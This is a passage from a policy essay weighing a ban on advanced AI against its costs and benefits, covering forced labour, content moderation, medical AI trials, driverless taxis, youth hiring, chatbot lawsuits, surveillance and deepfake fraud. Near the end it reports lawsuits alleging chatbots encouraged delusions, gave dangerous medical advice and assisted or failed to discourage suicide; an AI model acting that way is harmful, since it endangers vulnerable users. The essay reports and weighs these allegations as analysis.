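The case is sometimes useful to opponents of a ban, because machines allowed farmers to manage without the workers. If Congress had outlawed the harvester in the same year, growers would have had to pay more or grow fewer tomatoes, and some might have turned to workers with no legal protection. But the harvester involved no reasoning, and switching crops required no machine. Farms did not bring back slavery after losing half a million workers, partly because it was illegal.

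British chimney sweeps used to send small boys up narrow flues to scrape out the soot. Many of the boys came from poor families or workhouses, and some suffocated, suffered burns or later developed scrotal cancer from the soot. In 1803 reformers in London founded a society to replace the boys, and the inventor George Smart soon produced a brush on jointed rods that a sweep could push up from the fireplace. Parliament forbade anyone under 21 to climb chimneys in 1840, but the authorities rarely enforced it. In 1875 a sweep sent 11-year-old George Brewster up a flue at a hospital near Cambridge, and the boy died. Parliament then required sweeps to get a licence through the police, and the practice largely ended.

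For about seventy years, boys did work that a machine could have done. Householders thought the brush made more mess, and some would have had to rebuild flues with sharp bends. Boys were also very cheap. The second premise was false for most chimneys throughout this period, yet forced labour continued because the fourth was true.

Camel owners in the Gulf wanted the lightest possible jockeys for races, and traffickers supplied them with boys from countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sudan, some only four or five years old. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates banned child jockeys in 2005 under pressure from human rights groups. Qatar had already asked a Swiss company to develop a robot jockey, and trainers in both countries soon adopted small remote-controlled robots with a whip and a loudspeaker. A UNICEF-backed programme sent more than a thousand boys home from the Emirates. Campaigners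 still reported some child jockeys there in 2010.

Of the six cases, this one best supports the view that machines end forced labour, because owners who wanted to keep racing had an easy substitute. Ending the use of boys also required a change in the law, since traffickers had been supplying them for decades and owners had shown little interest in alternatives. A ban on advanced AI would not affect the robots, because the trainer makes the decisions from a car beside the track.

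In 1993 India banned employing people to clean dry latrines by hand, and in 2013 it extended the ban to cleaning sewers and septic tanks without protective equipment. The government told parliament that 377 people died cleaning sewers and septic tanks between 2019 and 2023, or about 75 a year. Toxic gas causes many of the deaths. Most of the workers are Dalits, whom the caste system has long confined to such work. Cities have had suction lorries for decades, and an Indian company has sold a sewer-cleaning robot since 2018. But a contractor can hire a man with a rope and bucket for a few hundred rupees, some lanes are too narrow for a lorry, and prosecutions are rare.

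Much of this is unsafe labour rather than forced labour in the ILO's sense, although a man who cannot get other work because of his caste has little choice. More capable robots might eventually be cheap enough to replace him. In the meantime, buying more of the existing machines and prosecuting contractors would save many of the same lives.

**Uzbekistan's cotton.** For decades the Uzbek government sent teachers, nurses, students and children into the fields each autumn to pick cotton. Machines had harvested much of the crop in Soviet times, but farms stopped using them while the state supplied workers at little cost. After a long international boycott, the government raised pickers' pay and stopped forcing people to pick, and the ILO found no systematic forced labour in the 2021 harvest. People still picked most of the cotton by hand, so machines played little part in the change. Higher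 pay made the third of the four premises false, and political reform made the fourth false.

Six well-known cases are not a representative sample, and historians would be less likely to remember machines quietly replacing forced workers than a scandal. Still, the fourth premise seems to matter most, because coercion continued in Britain while a substitute was on sale and ended in Uzbekistan without one.

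### Who is in forced labour now

The latest worldwide estimate is that 27.6 million people, or 3.5 in every thousand, were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, 2.7 million more than in 2016. It comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the ILO, the anti-slavery group Walk Free and the UN's migration agency, IOM. The report combines household surveys in dozens of countries with records of trafficking victims, so the total is uncertain, and it probably misses many people on fishing boats and in other isolated places. Westerby (2026), in *Trafficking and Modern Slavery*, and Walk Free's *Global findings* still use the same research's wider total of about 50 million people in modern slavery, which includes 22 million in forced marriages.

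Governments impose 3.9 million of the 27.6 million cases of forced labour. More than half of these involve the abuse of prison labour, and about a quarter involve the abuse of military conscription. Officials often impose such work to punish or control people, so machines that could do the same work would not necessarily free the prisoners. Another 6.3 million people are in forced commercial sexual exploitation, and there is little reason to expect AI to reduce this abuse.

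The remaining 17.3 million work for private employers in other parts of the economy. The table gives the shares for adults and lists the machines most likely to replace them.

| Sector | Share of adults | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Services other than domestic work | 32.0% | General models for some office work; more capable robots for kitchens and cleaning |
| Manufacturing | 18.7% | Ordinary machines for many tasks, though sewing soft cloth is still difficult |
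| Construction | 16.3% | Robots that can cope with a changing site, perhaps using general models |
| Agriculture | 12.3% | Existing harvesters for grain and cotton; more capable robots for soft fruit |
| Domestic work | 8.2% | Household robots, probably using general models |
| Mining and quarrying | 1.4% | Existing drills and diggers |
| Other work, including begging and crime | 11.1% | Mostly none, apart from AI that can run online scams |

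Advanced AI might help most in construction, domestic work, some services and parts of farming and manufacturing. These sectors are large, so the fact that today's machines already dig coal isn't enough to dismiss the argument against a ban. But employers won't necessarily buy a machine just because it could do the job. According to the ILO, Walk Free and IOM, the most common form of coercion is withholding wages, which affects 36% of people in forced labour. These workers stay because they fear losing the money they have already earned. An employer who pays workers late or not at all has little reason to invest in a robot.

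Onmanorama's *forced labour generates 236 billion illegal profits per year* (2024) reports the ILO's estimate that forced labour makes $236 billion a year in illegal profits, which works out at about $10,000 for each person in privately imposed forced labour. Sexual exploitation accounts for most of these profits, so the profit from a typical coerced builder or farmhand is much lower. A robot that cost as much each year as a free worker's wage would struggle to compete with a coerced worker.

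Forced labour also persists in rich countries, even though they have more machines than poor ones. The rate is 4.4 per thousand people in high-income countries, about 3 in middle-income countries and 6.3 in low-income countries. Much of the explanation is that adult migrant workers are more than three times as likely as other workers to be in forced labour, often because they owe money to a recruiter or would lose their visa if they left. Better labour inspection and visas that let people change employer would therefore help workers whose jobs are not about to be automated.

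General models could replace forced workers almost directly in online scams. The UN's human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to defraud strangers by text message. The global estimate for 2021 was only 32,000 people forced into illicit activities, so the problem may have grown quickly or the surveys may have missed much of it. Because a chatbot can write persuasive messages in many languages, gangs that used one might hold fewer captives but cheat far more people, which would shift some of the suffering to the victims of fraud.

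### Data labelling and content moderation

AI systems also depend on unpleasant human work. Developers usually need people to label examples before a model can recognise a picture of a wound or refuse to describe a murder. Social media companies employ moderators to look at posts that users or software have flagged, including videos of killings and child abuse.

Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help make OpenAI's chatbot safer. One described recurring visions after reading a particularly disturbing passage. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2024 lawyers for moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic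 stress disorder. Those moderators were part of a lawsuit, so the reports can't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally, but they are strong evidence that the work can do serious harm.

Most of this labour is unsafe rather than forced, because the workers can resign. But some of the moderators in Kenya had moved there from other African countries and said they feared losing their right to stay if they resigned.

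AI is already taking over some data labelling and content moderation. Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than workers hired online for most of the tasks they tested, at a small fraction of the price. Developers use models to grade other models' answers, and platforms use software to block known abusive images before anyone sees them. People still check difficult cases and train the software to recognise new kinds of abuse.

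A ban would have mixed effects on content moderators and data labellers. The narrow software that blocks known images would stay legal under all the current proposals, as would many models that can sort text. But a ban could delay more capable models that might spare moderators the most disturbing decisions, such as whether an ambiguous video shows a real killing. It would also reduce the demand for labelling by stopping companies from training their next models. Some labellers would escape harmful work, but others would lose wages they depend on. Some of the lost jobs would have much better conditions, since developers increasingly pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check examples. Counsellors, shorter shifts and blurred images would help moderators whether or not there was a ban.

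### Keeping today's machines

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that a ban on future AI would leave today's machines running. Farmers would keep their harvesters, trainers their robot jockeys, and mining companies their driverless trucks. Factories would keep the welding robots that appear to reduce injuries. A ban would therefore prolong present conditions, but it would not bring back the manual work that machines have already replaced.

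This reply shows that the comparison with Poritrin fails, because there a whole society gives up thinking machines. It applies less well to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would probably also remove some of the strongest general models now in use. But those models mainly write software, draft documents and answer questions. If they disappeared, companies would hire programmers and clerks to do that work or leave some of it undone. These workers have other options, so employers would find it hard to coerce them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that coercion is more common in work that needs effort and little specialised skill.

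Prolonging present conditions can still do great harm, because 27.6 million people are in forced labour. About 8 million of them work in private manufacturing, construction, farming and mining. Suppose that without a ban, advanced AI would have reduced that 8 million by a tenth. This fraction is invented, and the history of the climbing boys suggests it may be too high. A ban that delayed the reduction by ten years would add 8 million person-years of forced labour. Adults in this kind of forced labour spend an average of 15.4 months in it, so about 6 million people would be trapped for about that long.

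If a ban prolonged forced labour, the harm would be serious, although it would hardly appear in DALYs. But it is very uncertain whether a ban would prolong forced labour or reduce it. If advanced AI raised demand for hand-dug minerals, or left free workers poorer and easier to coerce, a ban would reduce forced labour.

A ban could make conditions worse than they are today if demand for some kinds of work grew while machines did not improve. Care for old people is the most likely example. The World Health Organization expects the number of people aged 80 or over to triple between 2020 and 2050, to 426 million. Many will need somebody to lift, wash and feed them, which robots still do badly. Families in rich countries already hire migrants for this work, often on visas that tie them to one employer. If a ban delayed capable household robots by twenty years, more families would hire such workers,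 and more of the workers might be unable to leave their employers.

All four premises could be true for a live-in carer on a tied visa. The third might be false if families or governments paid enough to attract free workers, although many families could not afford to without public money. The fourth depends mostly on the visa. A government that banned advanced AI could also let migrant carers change employers in the same year.

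## Illness and injury that advanced AI could prevent

The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that the world lost about 2.9 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to illness and injury in 2021, roughly a hundred times the yearly loss from injuries at work. Opponents of a ban therefore often argue that patients will die during each year of delay from conditions that advanced AI could have helped doctors treat.

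That argument depends on how much illness and injury AI can prevent, how soon, and whether a particular ban would forbid the AI that does it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the best evidence on medical AI concerns narrow systems that read images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

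The largest trial is Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

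The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The difference is 12%, or about 11 women out of 53,000, and could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual kind, and the result met that criterion. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by presenting the 12% as an established reduction.

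The improvement at the screening itself was clearer. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced the amount of reading by 44%. The usual method caught 73.8% of cancers, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, and AI raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. False alarms did not rise significantly.

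It is less clear how many lives this will save. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. The panel thinks early detection will help these women because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but the trial did not measure deaths. The most certain benefit so far is the time AI saves radiologists, who are scarce in many countries.

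A program that only scores mammograms would stay legal under every current proposal.

### A lung drug designed with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as a drug target and another to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. This usually takes three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, or two and a half to four by the company's own estimate.

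The company then tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air in one breath than before, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The *TechBio* review puts the smallest improvement that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. This is encouraging, but the trial split the patients into four groups of about 18, and effects in groups that small often shrink in larger trials.

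The larger trial, announced in July 2026, will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, the company expects first results in December 2029 and hopes for approval in September 2030. It identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost eleven years if nothing went wrong. AI probably saved between one and three and a half years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

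Insilico chose its target three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the discovery did not require one of today's leading general models. But the Sanders-Casar bill might still cover drug-design software, because the ability to help design chemical weapons is one of the characteristics it forbids. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. The program proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Unless the bill exempts licensed drug developers, it could forbid narrow medical tools even though it is aimed at superintelligence.

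### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training see most patients. It worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, an assistant built on a general model. The assistant checks an officer's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red rating. In a study of about 40,000 visits, officers who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and left out 32% fewer important details of patients' histories, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. The study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), calculates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, and treatment errors in 29,000.

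Doctors counted those errors by reviewing records of the visits, so the study could not show whether patients recovered faster. A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tracked outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the assistant. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had it and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit to patients, and any benefit is probably modest.

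Experts were more likely to judge the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officers used the assistant. The tool cost four cents a patient and reduced spending on antibiotics by about fifteen cents a patient. Officers did not always take its advice, so some of the potential benefit was lost. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed only about a fifth. A more capable model would not necessarily lead officers to follow more of the warnings.

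The trial could also have missed rare but important successes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and, prompted by the assistant, sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

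The assistant in the trial used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The Sanders-Casar pause would leave GPT-4o in use, although the bill's permanent rules might not, since they also cover models that can deceive people. A pause would withhold any extra benefit from later models, which the Kenyan trial did not estimate.

### Driverless taxis

The evidence that AI prevents injuries is much stronger for driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places at the same times of day and week. The taxis had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (the plausible range is 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer that caused serious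 injury or death (78% to 100%).

How Waymo's taxis compare with human drivers on crashes depends heavily on the time of day. People crash most often between midnight and 4 a.m., when the taxis are unusually busy. Human drivers working the same hours and routes as the taxis would have crashed 41% to 71% more often than the average driver.

The researchers all work for Waymo, so an independent check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million earlier miles. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial bumps, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. To make the comparison fair, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this subjective standard, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes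 than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Only 64 driverless crashes met the standard, too few for reliable results in each city. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin.

Neither study can show how many deaths the taxis prevent. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded by June 2026. Both studies also exclude harm that doesn't involve a crash. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions taxis that blocked emergency vehicles, and cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's, which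 adds to traffic.

If every car were as safe as Waymo's taxis appear to be, most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths a year would not happen. But more than nine in ten of those deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, and the taxis are expensive and run on roads the company has mapped in advance. Helmets, lower speed limits and better buses would save lives sooner in most of these places. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent these measures, and it probably wouldn't stop the taxis either, because driving is a single task that requires none of the abilities the ban would forbid.

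### Amodei's compressed century

None of these results comes from the kind of system the bills are mainly meant to stop. The best-known argument that such systems would transform medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei imagines AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He predicts it would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

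He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, that make many other advances possible. He argues that these discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity, since the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made and most don't depend on one another, millions of tireless experts could pursue them all at once and make them at least ten times faster.

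Amodei thinks advanced AI could eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan. He calls these predictions guesses. He also runs a company that sells AI, although he is unusually frank in the essay about what might slow progress. Nick Bostrom's calculation of how much risk superintelligence would justify depends on a similar hope for longer life.

### Limits that intelligence may not remove

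**Trial times.** Cells grow and patients recover at their own speed, so faster drug discovery doesn't shorten trials. If a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test and approve, discovering it ten times faster reduces the total from 11 years to 7.4, and even instant discovery would leave seven years of testing and approval.

Amodei has two good replies. First, researchers can test many drugs at once, so many could follow soon after the first even if the first takes a long time. Second, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect would need fewer. He points out that regulators authorised Covid vaccines within about nine months, but that case was unusually favourable because the virus was infecting trial volunteers quickly and governments paid for factories before the results were in.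 A drug meant to slow ageing might take decades to test unless researchers find a reliable early sign that it works.

Amodei accepts that biological data are often poor and that more intelligence cannot always make up for missing measurements. He expects AI to direct new experiments as well as analyse old ones. This strengthens his argument, but it also makes the benefits depend on laboratories, equipment and money as much as on software.

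**Cost and access.** A new cure may not reach everyone who needs it. In 2013 Gilead began selling a pill that cures most cases of hepatitis C, for $84,000 a course. Generic manufacturers now charge less than $100, yet the disease still killed more than 200,000 people in 2022, partly because most infected people had never been diagnosed. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Cheap advice could spread faster than expensive drugs, as the four-cent Kenyan assistant suggests, but clinics still need medicines and staff to act on it.

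The events of 2026 support the first half of Amodei's argument better than the second. AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics, as he expected, and some of that ability will surely carry over to biology. But rentosertib, one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, has only just reached its final trial, and even if the kind of AI Amodei describes already existed, it might need several years to show results in patients. The slow progress of current AI-designed drugs is therefore weak evidence against him, and better evidence that a ban imposed now would cause few deaths in its first years, because most of the treatments it delayed would not have reached patients until the 2030s.

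### The cost of a five-year delay

The cost of delaying a single treatment can be estimated with one multiplication:

healthy years lost = deaths a year × share of patients reached × share of their deaths prevented × healthy years gained per life saved × years of delay

Breast cancer kills about 700,000 women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The other inputs here are invented. Suppose a new drug would eventually reach half of these women, prevent a fifth of the deaths among them, and give each woman it saves another 15 years of healthy life. It would save 70,000 lives a year. A five-year delay would result in 350,000 more deaths and the loss of 5.25 million years of healthy life.

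The five-year delay would push back the whole rollout, so patients would eventually lose the equivalent of five years of full use, even though hospitals would take years to adopt the drug. They would lose less if a better drug replaced this one before the rollout was complete.

The result depends heavily on what the permitted systems could do.

| If AI that the ban permits... | Average delay | Lives lost | Healthy years lost |
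|---|---|---|---|
| could not find the drug | 5 years | 350,000 | 5.25 million |
| would find it two years late | 2 years | 140,000 | 2.1 million |
| has an even chance of finding it on time, and otherwise can't | 2.5 years | 175,000 | 2.6 million |
| would find it just as soon | None | 0 | 0 |

Rentosertib suggests that the last row is realistic for some drugs, if the law permits the narrow systems that design them. The first row is more likely for treatments that depend on a discovery as fundamental as CRISPR, if Amodei is right that only very capable AI would make many such discoveries quickly.

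Even in the first row, one drug accounts for little of the 2 billion healthy years that patients and workers lost in the earlier hypothetical ban. Reaching that total would take about 380 such drugs, or a five-year delay in eliminating about a seventh of the world's illness and injury. A loss that large is possible if hundreds of major discoveries depend on powerful AI and hospitals in poor countries can afford the resulting treatments.

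## Suffering that AI causes today

Supporters of a ban can also point to people whom AI has already hurt, such as workers who lost their jobs, teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots, and victims of surveillance and fraud. Such a harm counts towards H, the everyday harm in the sum for a ban's effects, only if AI causes it and the ban would remove the system responsible. For several of the best-documented harms, the ban would leave that system in place.

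### Robots and deaths in middle age

Automation can kill people who don't work with the machines. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared American counties between 1993 and 2007 and found that death rates among people aged 45 to 54 rose more where industrial robots spread faster. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about eight more deaths per 100,000 men of that age and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The extra deaths came from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, and the mix of causes varied with age and sex.

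Roughly 550 in every 100,000 American men of that age died each year, so eight more is an increase of about 1.5%. But the age group had some 40 million people, and if every county had gained one robot per 1,000 workers, about 2,400 more of them would have died each year. Ang and colleagues' estimate of extra deaths at work is much smaller, at 42 a year.

Counties lose factories, and people die young, for many reasons besides robots. Like Gihleb and colleagues, the researchers therefore predicted the number of robots in each county from the industries it already had, so a heroin problem in an Ohio county could not have affected the prediction. They also adjusted for each county's location, population and economy at the start. Still, towns that depended on cars and metalworking might have declined even without robots.

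An earlier study by much the same team supports this explanation. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, found that opioid deaths rose more in manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant closed than in those where the plants stayed open. This is good evidence that losing a town's main employer can cause deaths, whatever the reason for the closure.

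Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien calculate in their research brief, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, that automation can account for 12% of the rise in overdose deaths over the period. (Penn LDI describes this as a 12% increase in overdose deaths, which is a different claim.) Automation also accounts for 22% of the rise in applications to one federal disability programme and 12% of the rise for another. The number of people receiving benefits didn't grow, because most of the extra applicants failed to qualify.

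Robots caused a smaller rise in suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men in states with generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Deaths rose more in states with low minimum wages or "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Generous states differ from others in many ways, so this finding is less secure than the main one, but it fits the milder effects of robots in Germany.

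Income support would not prevent all the harm, because some of it falls on people who keep their jobs. Norway has one of the world's most generous welfare systems, yet *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) found that sick leave in manufacturing there lasted about 1.7 days longer after firms brought in robots, and around five days longer among manual workers with routine tasks.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

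Nobody has yet linked deaths to job losses from AI. The evidence so far concerns hiring, and it is mixed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). This widely reported gap was 15% a year earlier.

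Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where AI mainly helps people do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not say that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work easily explains why beginners suffered while their older colleagues did not. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of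 young people in the United States and Britain.

The pattern in France is much the same. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations by March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. Young people who already had permanent jobs in exposed occupations were also leaving them 23% less often. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, the central bank's summary of the study, adds that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms. A translator who graduated this summer therefore has fewer openings to apply for, even though young translators who already have permanent jobs are more likely to stay in them.

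In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs that AI could most easily replace. Hiring in coding jobs did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so the drop may have come from firms hiring too many programmers during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also mentioned American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration.

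The studies may conflict less than they seem. The Canadian age group includes schoolchildren with summer jobs, who were unlikely to be competing with chatbots, and a household survey can easily miss a change confined to a few occupations. But the Canadian figures also show how easily someone could blame AI for a job market that worsened for all young people. It is fairly likely that AI has closed off some entry-level work in the United States and France, and unlikely that it has caused mass unemployment anywhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes the net effect on jobs as still uncertain.

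None of these studies measures suffering. A graduate who spends an extra six months looking for work may become seriously depressed, or she may be all right living with her parents. The evidence from the American counties suggests that the danger is greatest where many people lose work at once and have little to fall back on.

### Chatbots in court and in clinical trials

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of intimate conversations with one of them. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its product to make children dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided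 whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

The states' cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

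OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show whether these conversations help or harm them.

Individual tragedies also can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a billion users with that same rate, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Lawyers could therefore find heartbreaking cases even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused. A transcript can still show that a chatbot's responses to a particular child were indefensible, and that is enough for a court to hold the company responsible.

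Randomised trials can measure the average effect, and the best-known one is encouraging. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got access to Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy conversations written by experts, and the others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had dropped by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. About two-fifths of the Therabot group's improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway, but the remaining 3.5 points is a worthwhile benefit.

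Staff read the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger or Therabot gave bad advice. A teenager talking to a companion chatbot late at night has no such supervision. The comparison with a waiting list also favors Therabot, because people on the list get no attention.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

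It is reasonable to believe both that chatbots have badly harmed some vulnerable users and that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve depression. Nobody knows which effect is larger across all users.

### Surveillance, fraud and control over information

The harm from surveillance is clearest in Xinjiang, in western China, where police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which Uyghurs and other Muslims to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app and reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the system flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. A leaked official bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in the *China Cables* (2019), records that the platform listed more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious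 in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps.

This is severe suffering on a large scale, and the government's own documents confirm it. It is harder to say how much of it AI caused. Checking an electricity bill against a limit doesn't require AI, and a government determined to intern a minority could have done so from paper lists, as other governments have. The software probably made the campaign faster and wider.

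Fraud causes much smaller losses to each victim but reaches many more people. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Arup confirmed the fraud. A large company can absorb such a loss far more easily than a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice.

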